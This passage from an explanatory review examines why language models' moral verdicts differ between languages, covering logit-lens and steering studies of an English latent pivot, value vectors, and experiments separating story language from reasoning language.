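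A more direct test would make the Hindi tokens longer. Mehta and colleagues developed a way to add longer tokens to a finished model's vocabulary, based on words and parts of words that the model already assembles internally. The method requires some further training on text in the language, but this training adjusts only the numbers that represent each token. Researchers could give one copy of a model new Hindi tokens and train a second copy on the same text without them. If the Hindi verdicts moved closer to the English ones only in the first copy, fragmentation would be a cause of the original difference.

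## English inside the model and the place of value concepts

The internal-processing hypothesis concerns a model's middle layers, which come after the early layers combine tokens into words and before the last layers prepare a reply. Researchers have good evidence that many models rely on English in these middle layers, whatever language the user writes in, but it is much less clear that this changes the models' moral verdicts.

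### Reading a middle layer

Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as its state. To choose the next word, the model compares the last layer's state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. States have the same length in every layer, so researchers can apply this final step to an earlier layer and see which words come out. They call this method the logit lens. For the state h_j in layer j, it gives token t the probability

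P_j(t) = exp(u_t · h_j) / Σ_s exp(u_s · h_j)

where u_t is the stored list for token t, the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products, and the sum covers every token s in the vocabulary. In the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output. In a middle layer, it gives roughly the word the model would produce if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English and only 0.13% Chinese. They needed words that clearly belong to one language, unlike "an", which occurs in English, French and German. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2 and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probability of each version directly.

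They used three kinds of prompt. A translation prompt gave four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate. A repetition prompt had the model repeat a Chinese word. A cloze prompt described something in Chinese, such as a thing people give as a gift and find in gardens, and left the model to supply the word. None of the prompts contained English.

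When the largest Llama 2 model translated words into Chinese, its 80 layers typically went through three phases:

| Layers | What the logit lens gives |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Nearly every token is about equally likely |
| 41–70 | The English word is more likely than the Chinese one |
| 71–80 | The correct Chinese word is more likely than the English one |

The same pattern appeared in the two smaller models and with the cloze prompts. For example, when the smallest model translated French *fleur* into Chinese, its middle layers gave "flower" and its last layer gave 花, the correct word. With the repetition prompts, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. For German, French and Russian, English still came first in most cases, even though repeating a word requires no translation.

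Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains the exception. All their Chinese words were single tokens, but only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones were. A model may rely more on English when it has no single token for a word in the other language. If so, splitting words into several tokens and relying on English could both contribute to a gap between Hindi and English verdicts, with the first increasing the second.

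### English words or concepts near English

Wendler and colleagues found that most of a middle layer's state in Llama 2 has little to do with the next word. They therefore reject the idea that the model translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back. They measured how closely each state lined up with the stored lists for the tokens, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The score stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. The rest of the state, which the logit lens does not show, may hold the context, the target language and other information that later layers use.

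They propose instead that the middle layers work with concepts that aren't specific to any language. The concept of a flower lies near the words for it in every language, but nearest to the English word, because the model learned mostly from English text. On this view, "flower" appears halfway through because it is the closest word to the concept, and the model never has to translate the English word into Chinese.

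In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that English plays a stronger role. They had four open models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, then checked whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote about a boat on a lake in French, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but function words such as *du* and *le* did not. In a Dutch sentence about growing vegetables, "growing" appeared in the middle layers several words before the model wrote *kweken*.

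Nouns and verbs generally went through English more often than grammatical words did. In Mandarin, the share of words that went through English was 71% for Gemma 2 27B, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and 41% for Aya 23 35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. Mandarin gives the clearest figures because some Dutch, French and German words are spelled as in English. If "water" appears in a middle layer while the model writes Dutch, it could be either the English or the Dutch word.

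The logit lens only reads states, so Schut and colleagues also changed them. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a state to strengthen or weaken a concept. For example, they can subtract the state for "hate" from the state for "love" and add the result while the model writes:

v = h(love) − h(hate)

h_new = h + γv

The number γ sets the strength of the vector's effect. Schut and colleagues computed vectors for 72 words in five languages. They had a model complete an open-ended prompt, such as the French for "He saw a", while adding the vector for a topic, such as animals. A second vector kept the reply in the intended language. They counted a reply as a success if the model used the topic word without repeating itself or producing nonsense.

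English vectors generally worked best, even for French sentences that the model completed in French. If the middle layers were neutral between languages, vectors from every language should have worked about equally well. If the model processed each language separately, French vectors should have worked best for French sentences. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose meaningful words in a space centered on English.

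Schut and colleagues take a position close to that of Wendler and colleagues, although they present it as a challenge. Both groups think the middle layers lean towards English, and Schut and colleagues also found that vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the space is shared. English vectors might also work better because the model represents English words more precisely, so averaging over a few sentences gives a cleaner direction.

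The two positions imply similar moral verdicts. Whether a model represents a Chinese story in English terms or in shared concepts near English, its verdict should be close to the one it gives on the same story in English.

### The pivot follows the training text

Llama 2 might rely on English because of something about the language itself, or only because so much of its training data was English. Models trained on Japanese help separate these explanations. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 with two other models of the same size. Swallow is a Llama 2 model trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

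When the models produced Japanese words, Llama 2's middle layers gave English words first, while Swallow's gave a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp's middle layers gave mostly Japanese, with almost no English when the prompt was also in Japanese. When LLM-jp replied in languages it had barely learned, its middle layers used both of its main languages, with more Japanese for Chinese replies and more English for French ones. The latent pivot therefore depends on the training text, and a model can have more than one.

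Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found something similar in a model whose developers set out to balance many languages. English was still the strongest language inside Aya 23 8B, but when the model translated from English into Chinese, its later middle layers also produced Japanese words. A version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese, by contrast, relied on Chinese through most of its layers, even when translating from English.

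In all three models that Trinley and colleagues tested, the language of the reply affected the middle layers more than the language of the prompt did. Much of what the logit lens picks up may therefore be preparation for the next word rather than understanding of the question. This limits what the method can show about moral judgment. If a test asks for the verdict as a number, the model has little language to produce, and its middle layers might look less English than when it writes a sentence.

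A model without an English pivot isn't necessarily better at other languages. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) found that the middle layers of Qwen3 32B lean towards English, but found no such lean in BLOOM 7.1B, an older and smaller model trained on a more even mix of languages. BLOOM solved fewer than 1% of the math problems in their test, while Qwen3 solved about two-thirds when the whole prompt was in one language.

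Tamo and colleagues also compared the states for the same prompt in English and in five other languages. The states grew more similar in the early layers, stayed similar through the middle layers and diverged in the last ones. The researchers then retrained only the last layers, which hold 3–5% of all parameters, and got both models to reply in the intended language over 98% of the time without losing accuracy. The content of a model's answer therefore seems partly separate from the language of the answer, at least in tasks with a correct answer.

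### When language and content enter

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied states from one run of a model into another. This method can show whether a middle layer's state affects the output, which the logit lens can't, and it doesn't rely on directions that researchers chose, as steering vectors do. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one language pair and badly in another, such as a sentence it could translate into English from Hindi but not from Kashmiri. They then took the state of the prompt's last token from the good run and put it into the bad run, one layer at a time.

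If the output improves, the copied state might have supplied the sentence's meaning, or only a general signal such as "write in English". To distinguish these, Qian and Scherrer repeated each test with a state from an unrelated sentence and with an average over all the good runs. Both could supply a general signal but not that sentence's meaning. They also tried adding the average difference between good and bad runs, to test whether a single direction is enough.

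In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the results fell into three stages:

- At layers 15 and 16, a copied state could make a model that was supposed to write another language write English instead. The state from an unrelated sentence worked as well as the one from the right sentence, and so did adding the average difference.
- At layer 17, the content of the copied state began to matter. In a reading test with four options, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 when the state came from the same question. With a state from a different question, it stayed at about 26%, close to chance.
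- At around layer 24, a copied state began to affect the choice between other target languages, although it rarely turned one close relative into another, such as Norwegian into Swedish.

Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B went through the same stages in the same order, and in both models the content appeared one layer after the English signal.

The English signal acted as a single direction, the same for every sentence, that the researchers could add to the model's state. All three models were base models, so they leaned towards English before anyone trained them as assistants. Post-training may strengthen or weaken this lean, but it can't be its only source.

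However, the copied state belonged to only one token, so information missing from it may have been elsewhere in the model. The tasks were translation and reading comprehension, where content means the facts of a passage. None of these results shows that the model represents "the parents acted wrongly" separately from the language of the story.

### Seven values in 16 languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, looked for seven value concepts inside language models: commonsense morality, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They studied three model families trained on different mixes of languages. Llama 2's training text was mostly English, Qwen's was mostly English and Chinese, and BLOOMZ's was more evenly mixed, with 30% English.

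For each value, they used pairs of texts that differ in that value. One pair for commonsense morality contrasts someone who exposed the truth about an employee spreading fake news with someone who covered it up. The researchers fed both texts to the model, took the state of the last token of each, and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ is the state for the text that fits the value and r₋ is the state for the text that doesn't. They computed a separate vector v for each value, language and layer, and tested each vector on new pairs by checking whether v · r₊ was larger than v · r₋. A useless vector would get this right half the time.

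These are the percentages of pairs that the vectors for deontology got right in each family's 7-billion-parameter model:

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hungarian | Tamil | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 97.5 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 81.4 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen | 97.0 | 89.7 | 93.5 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| BLOOMZ | 91.5 | 92.0 | 88.7 | 62.3 | 84.4 | 81.4 |

Llama 2 did much better in Hungarian than in Tamil, and BLOOMZ did the reverse. BLOOMZ's training text had no Hungarian, and Llama 2's had no reported Tamil or Swahili. Both models received the same machine translations, so bad translations can't explain the reversal. The amount of training text in a language seems to affect how clearly a model represents a duty in that language. The amount needn't be large, since Swahili made up only about 0.015% of BLOOMZ's text.

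Some of the other values have little to do with moral judgment. The utilitarianism pairs contrast a more pleasant event with a less pleasant one, such as getting free milkshakes and buying one. One fairness pair contrasts a mother doing yardwork with a mother cooking, so the fairness vector may measure only how stereotypical a sentence is. Commonsense morality and deontology come closest to the verdicts people ask assistants for, but their examples are only a sentence or two long and have obvious answers.

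### How similar the value vectors are

Xu and colleagues compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the English and French vectors for the same value, such as fairness, had an average similarity of 0.95. Vectors for different values, such as fairness and truthfulness, averaged only 0.56, even when both were in English.

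The similarity varied with the mix of training text. In BLOOMZ, the four languages with the least text (Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa) had vectors unlike those of the others, though Tamil resembled its relative Telugu, and Swahili resembled Chichewa. In Llama 2, the non-English languages resembled one another more than they resembled English. This counts against the simplest version of the pivot hypothesis. If the model turned every language into English, the English vector should be close to all the others. The result fits better with shared concepts that are close to English but not identical to it. However, the non-English texts were all machine translations, which may have made them more alike.

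The vectors also transferred between languages, though unevenly. Xu and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if a vector from one language sorted pairs in a second language at least as well as the second language's own vector. They compared eight languages that both Llama 2 and BLOOMZ had learned. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, no other language's vectors matched the English vectors on English texts, but vectors from six of the other seven languages did at least as well on Indonesian texts as the Indonesian vectors. In the BLOOMZ model of about the same size, vectors from all seven other languages did at least as well on English texts as the English vectors.

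The English vectors in BLOOMZ sorted English texts well but often transferred poorly to other languages. For the steering experiments, this means that representing English precisely isn't enough to make a model's English vectors work in other languages. English vectors seem to work best in models that learned mostly from English, which supports Schut and colleagues' explanation.

Adding an English harmfulness vector to Llama 2's chat models changed their refusal rates in 11 other languages almost as much as adding each language's own vector did. Refusing a request is different from judging someone's conduct, though, and a model can detect harm without acting on it.

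Newer work finds similar directions for values but does not yet cover moral verdicts in several languages. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, a 2026 paper on Chinese social values, Qwen3 8B's internal states formed separate clusters for answers that fit a value and answers that conflict with it. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) tested steering on a values questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, but respondents to this kind of questionnaire rate how much a described person is like them, which is easier than judging a dispute. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists whether steering vectors transfer from English to other languages as an open question.

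### Why a pivot predicts agreement

If a model turned the paternity-test story into the same English-like state whatever language the user wrote in, and its later layers produced the verdict from that state, the verdict would be the same in English and Chinese. A latent pivot therefore explains why models' answers so often match across languages, as they did on most of Piper's survey questions, but it doesn't by itself explain why they sometimes differ.

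Zhong and colleagues asked Llama 2 and LLM-jp, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama 2's middle layers favored September, when American schools typically start, but its last layers gave the correct answer, April. LLM-jp's middle layers did not favor September. With a moral question, a model might similarly favor an American verdict in its middle layers and correct it before replying. Without that correction, its Japanese answer would move closer to its English one.

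To explain disagreement, the mapping into the shared space has to be incomplete. A simple formula shows two ways in which this could happen:

score = w · (m + c_L + e)

Here m is the meaning of the story, which is the same in every language. The constant c_L is what the model adds to every state in language L, and e is the error it makes in representing this story. The direction w determines how much each part of the state counts towards condemning the conduct. The score is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of condemning to the probability of excusing, so a score of 0 means a 50% probability of condemning.

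This formula is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for moral verdicts, and a real model may not judge stories along a single direction.

Suppose English adds nothing to each story's score and Chinese adds −0.4. A story that the model condemns with a probability of 50% in English drops to about 40% in Chinese, and one at 88% drops to about 83%. If the researchers always take the likelier verdict, a story at 58% in English flips because it drops to 48%, while the story at 88% keeps its verdict. A small constant therefore changes the verdict only in close cases, and always in the same direction. The constant is zero if c_L is perpendicular to w, meaning that the language changes the state only in ways that don't affect the verdict.

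The error e varies from story to story. For example, the German word *Schuld* can mean guilt or debt. If a model represented it as something between the two, it might judge a story about a broken promise differently in German, but not a story about a rude guest. Because such errors can make a verdict either harsher or more lenient, many of the flips would cancel out in the net shift.

The two mechanisms produce different patterns of flips. With a constant alone, every flip goes the same way, so the flip rate equals the net shift. Claude Sonnet 4's results between English and Chinese don't fit this pattern, because its flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. A constant could explain more of Ernie 4.5's results, where most flips went towards leniency, but a default answer or more lenient norms in Chinese text could also produce such a shift. Those experiments also changed the language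 in which the models wrote out their reasoning, which influences their answers separately from any lean in the middle layers.

Three studies give decent evidence that something like c_L exists. Qian and Scherrer switched a model to English by adding one direction. Zhong and colleagues took the change in Swallow's state between layer 26 and the final layer, layer 40, and averaged it over 30 words. When they added this average to the state in layer 26, the most likely word changed from English to Japanese. Schut and colleagues mixed the English and Dutch states for "the capital of Canada", and the model still named Ottawa about as accurately as before. The language of a state can therefore change while a simple fact stays the same.

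None of this shows that a language constant affects moral verdicts, and the value vectors of Xu and colleagues can't show it either. They subtract one text's state from another's in the same language, so any constant cancels:

(m₊ + c_L + e₊) − (m₋ + c_L + e₋) = (m₊ − m₋) + (e₊ − e₋)

The vectors for Chinese and English could be identical even if every Chinese story started 0.4 closer to being excused. The accuracy test compares two texts in the same language, so this constant difference cancels there too. A model could therefore rank covering up the truth as worse than exposing it in both languages, yet have a different threshold for what is acceptable in each.

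The lower accuracy for Tamil in Llama 2 and for Hungarian in BLOOMZ suggests that the error e is larger in languages with little or no training text. The too-little-text hypothesis predicts very similar errors, so evidence for them doesn't specifically support an English pivot.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that a model might have learned a different w for each language, for instance giving family duty more weight in Chinese than in English. Its verdicts would then differ between languages even if it represented every story perfectly. That would be the different-text hypothesis, and a strong English pivot would reduce the effect by making the judgments more similar.

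Researchers could test the constant in an open model. They would run several hundred dilemmas in English and Hindi, calculate the average difference between the Hindi and English states in a middle layer, and subtract it while the model judges the Hindi versions. If the Hindi condemnation rate moved towards the English one, and subtracting a random vector of the same length had no such effect, the constant would explain part of the gap. They should ask for the verdict as a number, because subtracting the difference might make the model reply in English. The translations would also have to keep the original setting, because if every Hindi version moved the story to India, the average difference would include the change of country as well as language.

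## Separating the language of the dilemma from the language of the reasoning

Studies that compare a model's verdicts in English and Chinese usually change both the language of the story and the language in which the model writes out its reasoning. Li and colleagues varied the two separately and found that the reasoning language shifts a model's overall severity about twice as much as the story's language does, although a few models account for most of that difference.

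### The four conditions

Each model judged every dilemma in four conditions. Ernie 4.5, for example, condemned the narrator in these percentages of the Reddit dilemmas:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4 | 30.9 |

An ordinary comparison uses only the top left and bottom right cells. It would show a drop of 24 points, but not whether the drop came from the language of the story or the language of the reasoning. The other two cells show that Ernie's rate falls by more than 20 points when only the reasoning language changes, and moves by less than 3 points when only the story's language changes.

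The experiment used 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 Chinese ones from CMoralEval. Li and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice CMoralEval items as first-person stories that ask whether the narrator did wrong. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit stories into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese stories into English. To set the reasoning language, the researchers told the model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese "who thinks exclusively in" that language, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

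Nine of the 13 models completed all four conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini didn't reason in Chinese even when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick don't write out separate reasoning.

Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of dilemmas that a model condemns when the story is in language s and the reasoning in language r. The two effects are

input effect = ½ ( |Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)| )

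reasoning effect = ½ ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| )

Each formula averages the two shifts that result from changing one language while the other stays fixed, ignoring direction. Ernie's input effect is (2.5 + 2.8) / 2, or about 2.7 points, and its reasoning effect is (21.2 + 26.5) / 2, or about 23.9 points.

### How much depends on a few models

Across the nine models, the reasoning effect averaged 7.16 points on the Reddit set and the input effect averaged 3.46. On the Chinese set, the averages were 6.88 and 3.34.

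Ernie has a large influence on the Reddit average. The average reasoning effect across all nine models is 7.16 points, but if Ernie's is 23.9, the other eight average about 5.1. Their average input effect is about 3.6 points, so without Ernie the reasoning effect is only about 1.4 times as large as the input effect.

These averages call for some caution because they don't match the condemnation rates that Li and colleagues report for each model. Applying the formulas to those rates gives a reasoning effect of 11.3 and an input effect of 7.2 on the Reddit set, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese set. At least some of the reported figures look wrong. For English stories, changing only the reasoning language raises Grok 4's condemnation rate by 19 points but flips only 12% of its verdicts, and the rate can't change by more than the share of verdicts that flip on the same dilemmas. The reasoning effect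 is larger than the input effect in both the original averages and the recalculated ones, so that finding is more reliable than the exact ratio.

Translation is a smaller problem here than in most comparisons between languages. When only the reasoning language changes, the model reads the same story, so a bad translation can't account for the difference by itself. A bad translation could still distort the effect of changing the story's language. Li and colleagues checked that ratings of the stories' moral content were similar in both languages (the correlations were 0.89 and 0.83), and two bilingual reviewers read a sample.

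They also repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate in place of DeepSeek-R1. Eight models completed it:

| Model | Reasoning effect (points) | Input effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 27.9 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| Nemotron | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| GLM | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Grok | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Average | 7.8 | 3.4 |

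The averages are close to the original ones, so the result doesn't depend on one translator. But the whole difference between the two effects comes from the first three models. In the other five, both effects average 3.3 points.

### Flips that cancel out

These effects are net shifts, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. If we count individual flips instead, the two factors look about equally important. On the Reddit set, changing only the input language flipped an average of 18.3% of verdicts, and changing only the reasoning language flipped 17.8%. On the Chinese set, the input language flipped more verdicts than the reasoning language, 16.1% compared with 13.1%.

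An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model condemns the narrator in 40 of 100 dilemmas when everything is in English:

| Change to Chinese | From condemned to excused | From excused to condemned | Flip rate | Condemned afterwards | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 10 | 8 | 18% | 38 | 2 points |
| Reasoning only | 13 | 5 | 18% | 32 | 8 points |

Both changes flip 18 verdicts. The reasoning language has four times the net effect because most of its flips go the same way.

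Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of replies that differed only in reasoning language, and the verdicts differed in 2,518 of them. Chinese reasoning gave the more lenient verdict in 1,710 of these pairs and the harsher one in 808, a net shift towards leniency of 6.9 percentage points across all pairs. Input-language flips largely cancel out within each model. The remaining shifts cancel out between models, because some models judge Chinese stories more harshly and others more leniently. In a regression on all the verdicts, the input language had no significant overall effect in either set.

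Changing the language of the dilemma is therefore about as likely to change the verdict on a single dispute as changing the language of the reasoning. The reasoning language has more effect on how harsh or lenient a model is overall.

Some of these flips would probably happen without any change of language, because rewording a story or writing a new chain of reasoning can also change a verdict. Li and colleagues didn't compare two English paraphrases or two chains of English reasoning, so the share of flips that language itself causes is unknown.

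The two changes also tend to affect the same dilemmas. If they worked independently, about 33% of the Reddit verdicts should have flipped under at least one of them, but only 22% differed between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that about half of the unstable dilemmas are vulnerable to either change. Some of the gap may instead come from verdicts that flipped with one change and flipped back with the other.

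### Severity and priorities

A model could become more lenient in Chinese because it cares about different things, or because it cares about the same things and needs a stronger reason to condemn someone. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues had five language models rate each story from −2 to 2 on six considerations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, purity and authority. One of the five, Qwen3-235B, also classified each story by whether it mainly involved family or institutional authority. The researchers used this to split the authority rating in two, which made seven considerations. A high rating means that the consideration guided the narrator. They then fitted this equation for each model and condition:

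log [ P(condemn) / P(excuse) ] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₇x₇

The x values are the story's ratings. The constant β₀ measures severity, since it sets the verdict when every rating is zero. The other β values measure how much each consideration affects the verdict.

For English stories in the Reddit set, Ernie's β₀ was 0.22 when it reasoned in English and −0.73 when it reasoned in Chinese. Ernie would therefore have a 55% chance of condemning the narrator of a story rated zero on everything when reasoning in English, and a 33% chance when reasoning in Chinese. The weight on care was nearly the same (−0.76 in English and −0.75 in Chinese), so acting out of care reduced the odds of condemnation by almost the same proportion in both languages.

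Averaged across the models, the rank correlation of the seven weights between conditions was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Swapping three pairs of neighbors in a ranking of seven gives roughly this value. Li and colleagues conclude that severity changes but priorities mostly stay the same. This fits Farid and colleagues' finding that models' reasoning is more alike across languages than their verdicts are.

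The weights show which stories a model tends to condemn, but not the reasons it gives. In one Reddit story, a couple who have lost their home because of their child's medical debts move in with relatives, who ask them to stop showering together. When everything was in English, a model condemned the hosts for restricting guests under extreme stress. When everything was in Chinese, it excused them on the grounds that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture.

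Li and colleagues present such cases as evidence that the reasoning language brings in different moral frameworks. But they picked cases where the reasons differed a lot, and the language of the dilemma changed along with the language of the reasoning, so the Chinese story could have prompted the remark about Chinese families. Local norms might determine the answer in some cases without changing the average weights much.

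### Rival explanations

#### Playing a native speaker

A model told to act as a native Chinese speaker may give the verdict it expects from a Chinese person. Li and colleagues tested this with 30 stories and three models, using a new prompt that told each model to answer in Chinese but apply exactly the moral standards it would use in English. When this prompt replaced the native-speaker prompt, the share of verdicts that flipped relative to the standard English prompt fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude.

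The paper describes these as reductions of 27%, 12% and 33%, but the percentages correspond to about four stories for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude. The test suggests that the instruction doesn't remove the effect, but the test is far too small to show how much of the effect comes from the role.

Ernie never reasoned in English when told to on Chinese-language stories from the Chinese set. Yet it condemned 43.6% of the narrators when told to reason in English, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. The language of its reasoning can't account for this 12-point gap, because Ernie reasoned in Chinese both times. Nor can the explanation it gave after the verdict, because the prompt asked for the verdict first. The most likely cause is the instruction itself, including the role it assigns.

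#### Incomplete compliance

Nearly all the models reasoned in Chinese when told to, but DeepSeek, Grok and Ernie often reasoned in Chinese about a Chinese story even when told to use English. These three models had an average reasoning effect of 10.7 points, compared with 5.2 for the six that complied over 90% of the time, even though reasoning in Chinese in both conditions should make the measured effect smaller.

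Li and colleagues take this as evidence that poor compliance didn't create the overall result. Results from the six compliant models support that conclusion, with an input effect of only 3.5 points. For the other three, though, the "reasoning effect" is partly misnamed, because it also includes any effect the instruction has without changing the language of the reasoning.

#### Shorter reasoning

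The models' reasoning in Chinese had about a quarter as many characters as their reasoning in English. Li and colleagues found that lenient verdicts tend to come with shorter reasoning, so the models might be more lenient in Chinese because they deliberate less.

Counting characters exaggerates the difference, because Chinese generally needs fewer characters for the same content, as *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) points out. "Paternity test" takes 14 characters in English, including the space, and four in Chinese (亲子鉴定). If Chinese needed a third as many characters on average, Chinese reasoning with a quarter as many characters as the English would contain about 75% as much content, not 25%.

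Experiments that turn reasoning on and off give some idea of how much the amount of reasoning could matter. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave five newer models 100 moral scenarios with their reasoning mode off (or at its minimum, for Gemini) and then on. The switch flipped 1% of verdicts each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. These rates are well below the 17.8% for changing the reasoning language, even though removing most or all of the reasoning is a bigger change than shortening it.

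The comparison is rough, because all five models already agreed on 79 of Madur's scenarios and the Reddit dilemmas include more close cases. Claude used only 33 reasoning tokens on average, so there was little reasoning to remove. Madur doesn't report whether reasoning made the models harsher or more lenient.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that written reasoning increased the weight models gave to achievement and pleasure, so the length of a reply may still be part of the explanation. Li and colleagues suggest comparing replies of matched length and adding a condition in which the model gives only its verdict.

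#### Tokenization

Changing the reasoning language doesn't change the story's tokens, so fragmentation of the story can't cause the reasoning effect. Fragmentation could contribute to the input effect. It could also have an effect when the model processes its own Chinese reasoning, but that seems unlikely to matter much for Ernie or DeepSeek, whose Chinese developers had good reason to tokenize Chinese efficiently.

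### Written reasoning and internal computation

Li and colleagues controlled the words the models wrote, but not the calculations that produced them. The written reasoning affects the verdict because it becomes part of the model's input. But the model's layers also process the story and the instruction directly, which could make one verdict more likely before the model writes any reasoning. A model that reasons in Chinese may also rely on English-like representations in its middle layers.

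To see how closely verdicts follow the written reasoning, the researchers measured the similarity of each pair of reasoning texts. Verdicts flipped in 19.3% of all pairs and in 14.5% of the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning. Where both the reasoning and the final explanation were very similar, only 2.9% flipped. This last figure is less informative than it looks because the explanation is written after the verdict to justify it, so two replies with opposite verdicts will rarely have similar explanations.

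The 14.5% figure suggests that similar reasoning often still leads to different verdicts. Part of the language effect may therefore come from outside the written reasoning, though the similarity score is crude and could miss one decisive sentence.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It found that models' moral explanations had nearly the same mix of reasoning stages across six quite different dilemmas, which may mean that the explanations follow a learned style more than the details of the case. A more direct check is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) did this in several languages by cutting the reasoning short or putting an error into its last step. If the answer stays the same despite the error, the model may be ignoring what it wrote. Researchers could test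 moral dilemmas the same way by pasting a model's Chinese reasoning, translated into English, into an English reply and checking whether the model then gives the same lenient verdict as it did in Chinese.

### People who judge in a foreign language

Li and colleagues compare their result with the foreign-language effect in people. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked 725 Spanish and English speakers about a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. When they read the dilemma in their native language, 18% would push him, compared with 44% in a foreign language. In the classic version, where the choice is whether to divert the train toward one man, about 80% would divert it in either language.

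Costa and colleagues tested English speakers and Spanish speakers in both languages, which let them rule out a simple cultural explanation. Both groups were more willing to push the man when the dilemma was in their foreign language. Among English speakers, 40% were willing in Spanish and 18% in English, while among Spanish speakers, 47% were willing in English and 19% in Spanish. Costa and colleagues think a foreign language weakens the emotional response to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that weaker emotion didn't account for the effect, and suggest that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language.

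The effect may also be smaller than these figures suggest. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later meta-analysis found it only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim, and even there it was very small. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect of language in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish well from an early age.

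The analogy with language models fails in several ways. Being more willing to sacrifice one person for five is different from being more lenient towards someone who has behaved badly. A model that learned both languages from the start of its training has no obvious foreign language, and seems closer to the Catalan students. If foreignness were the cause, a model that knew Chinese best should become more lenient when it reasons in English, but Ernie, from a Chinese company, became less lenient. Costa and colleagues also ran each session entirely in one language, so their experiment can't separate the effect of reading in a foreign language from the effect of thinking in one.

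Geipel and colleagues' explanation is easier to apply to a model than one based on emotion. A model may learn certain norms mostly in one language and then apply them less reliably when it writes in another.

### Implications for the four causes

Too little training text is a poor explanation for the reasoning effect, since English and Chinese both have plenty. Ernie showed a large effect even when it read the stories in the original English, and it was harsher when it reasoned in English, so it probably understood the stories. Misreading could explain some of the input-language flips, since it should cause errors in both directions, but so could changes in wording from translation.

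Different norms in Chinese text could make a model more lenient when it reasons in Chinese. That explanation predicts verdicts closer to those of Chinese speakers, but on the Chinese set the overall rate of condemnation moved further from theirs. The Chinese labels mark half of the narrators as in the wrong. The models condemned far fewer when they reasoned in English, and fewer still in Chinese. However, the 50% figure may partly reflect how Li and colleagues converted the multiple-choice items, and an overall rate doesn't show how often a model agrees with people on individual dilemmas.

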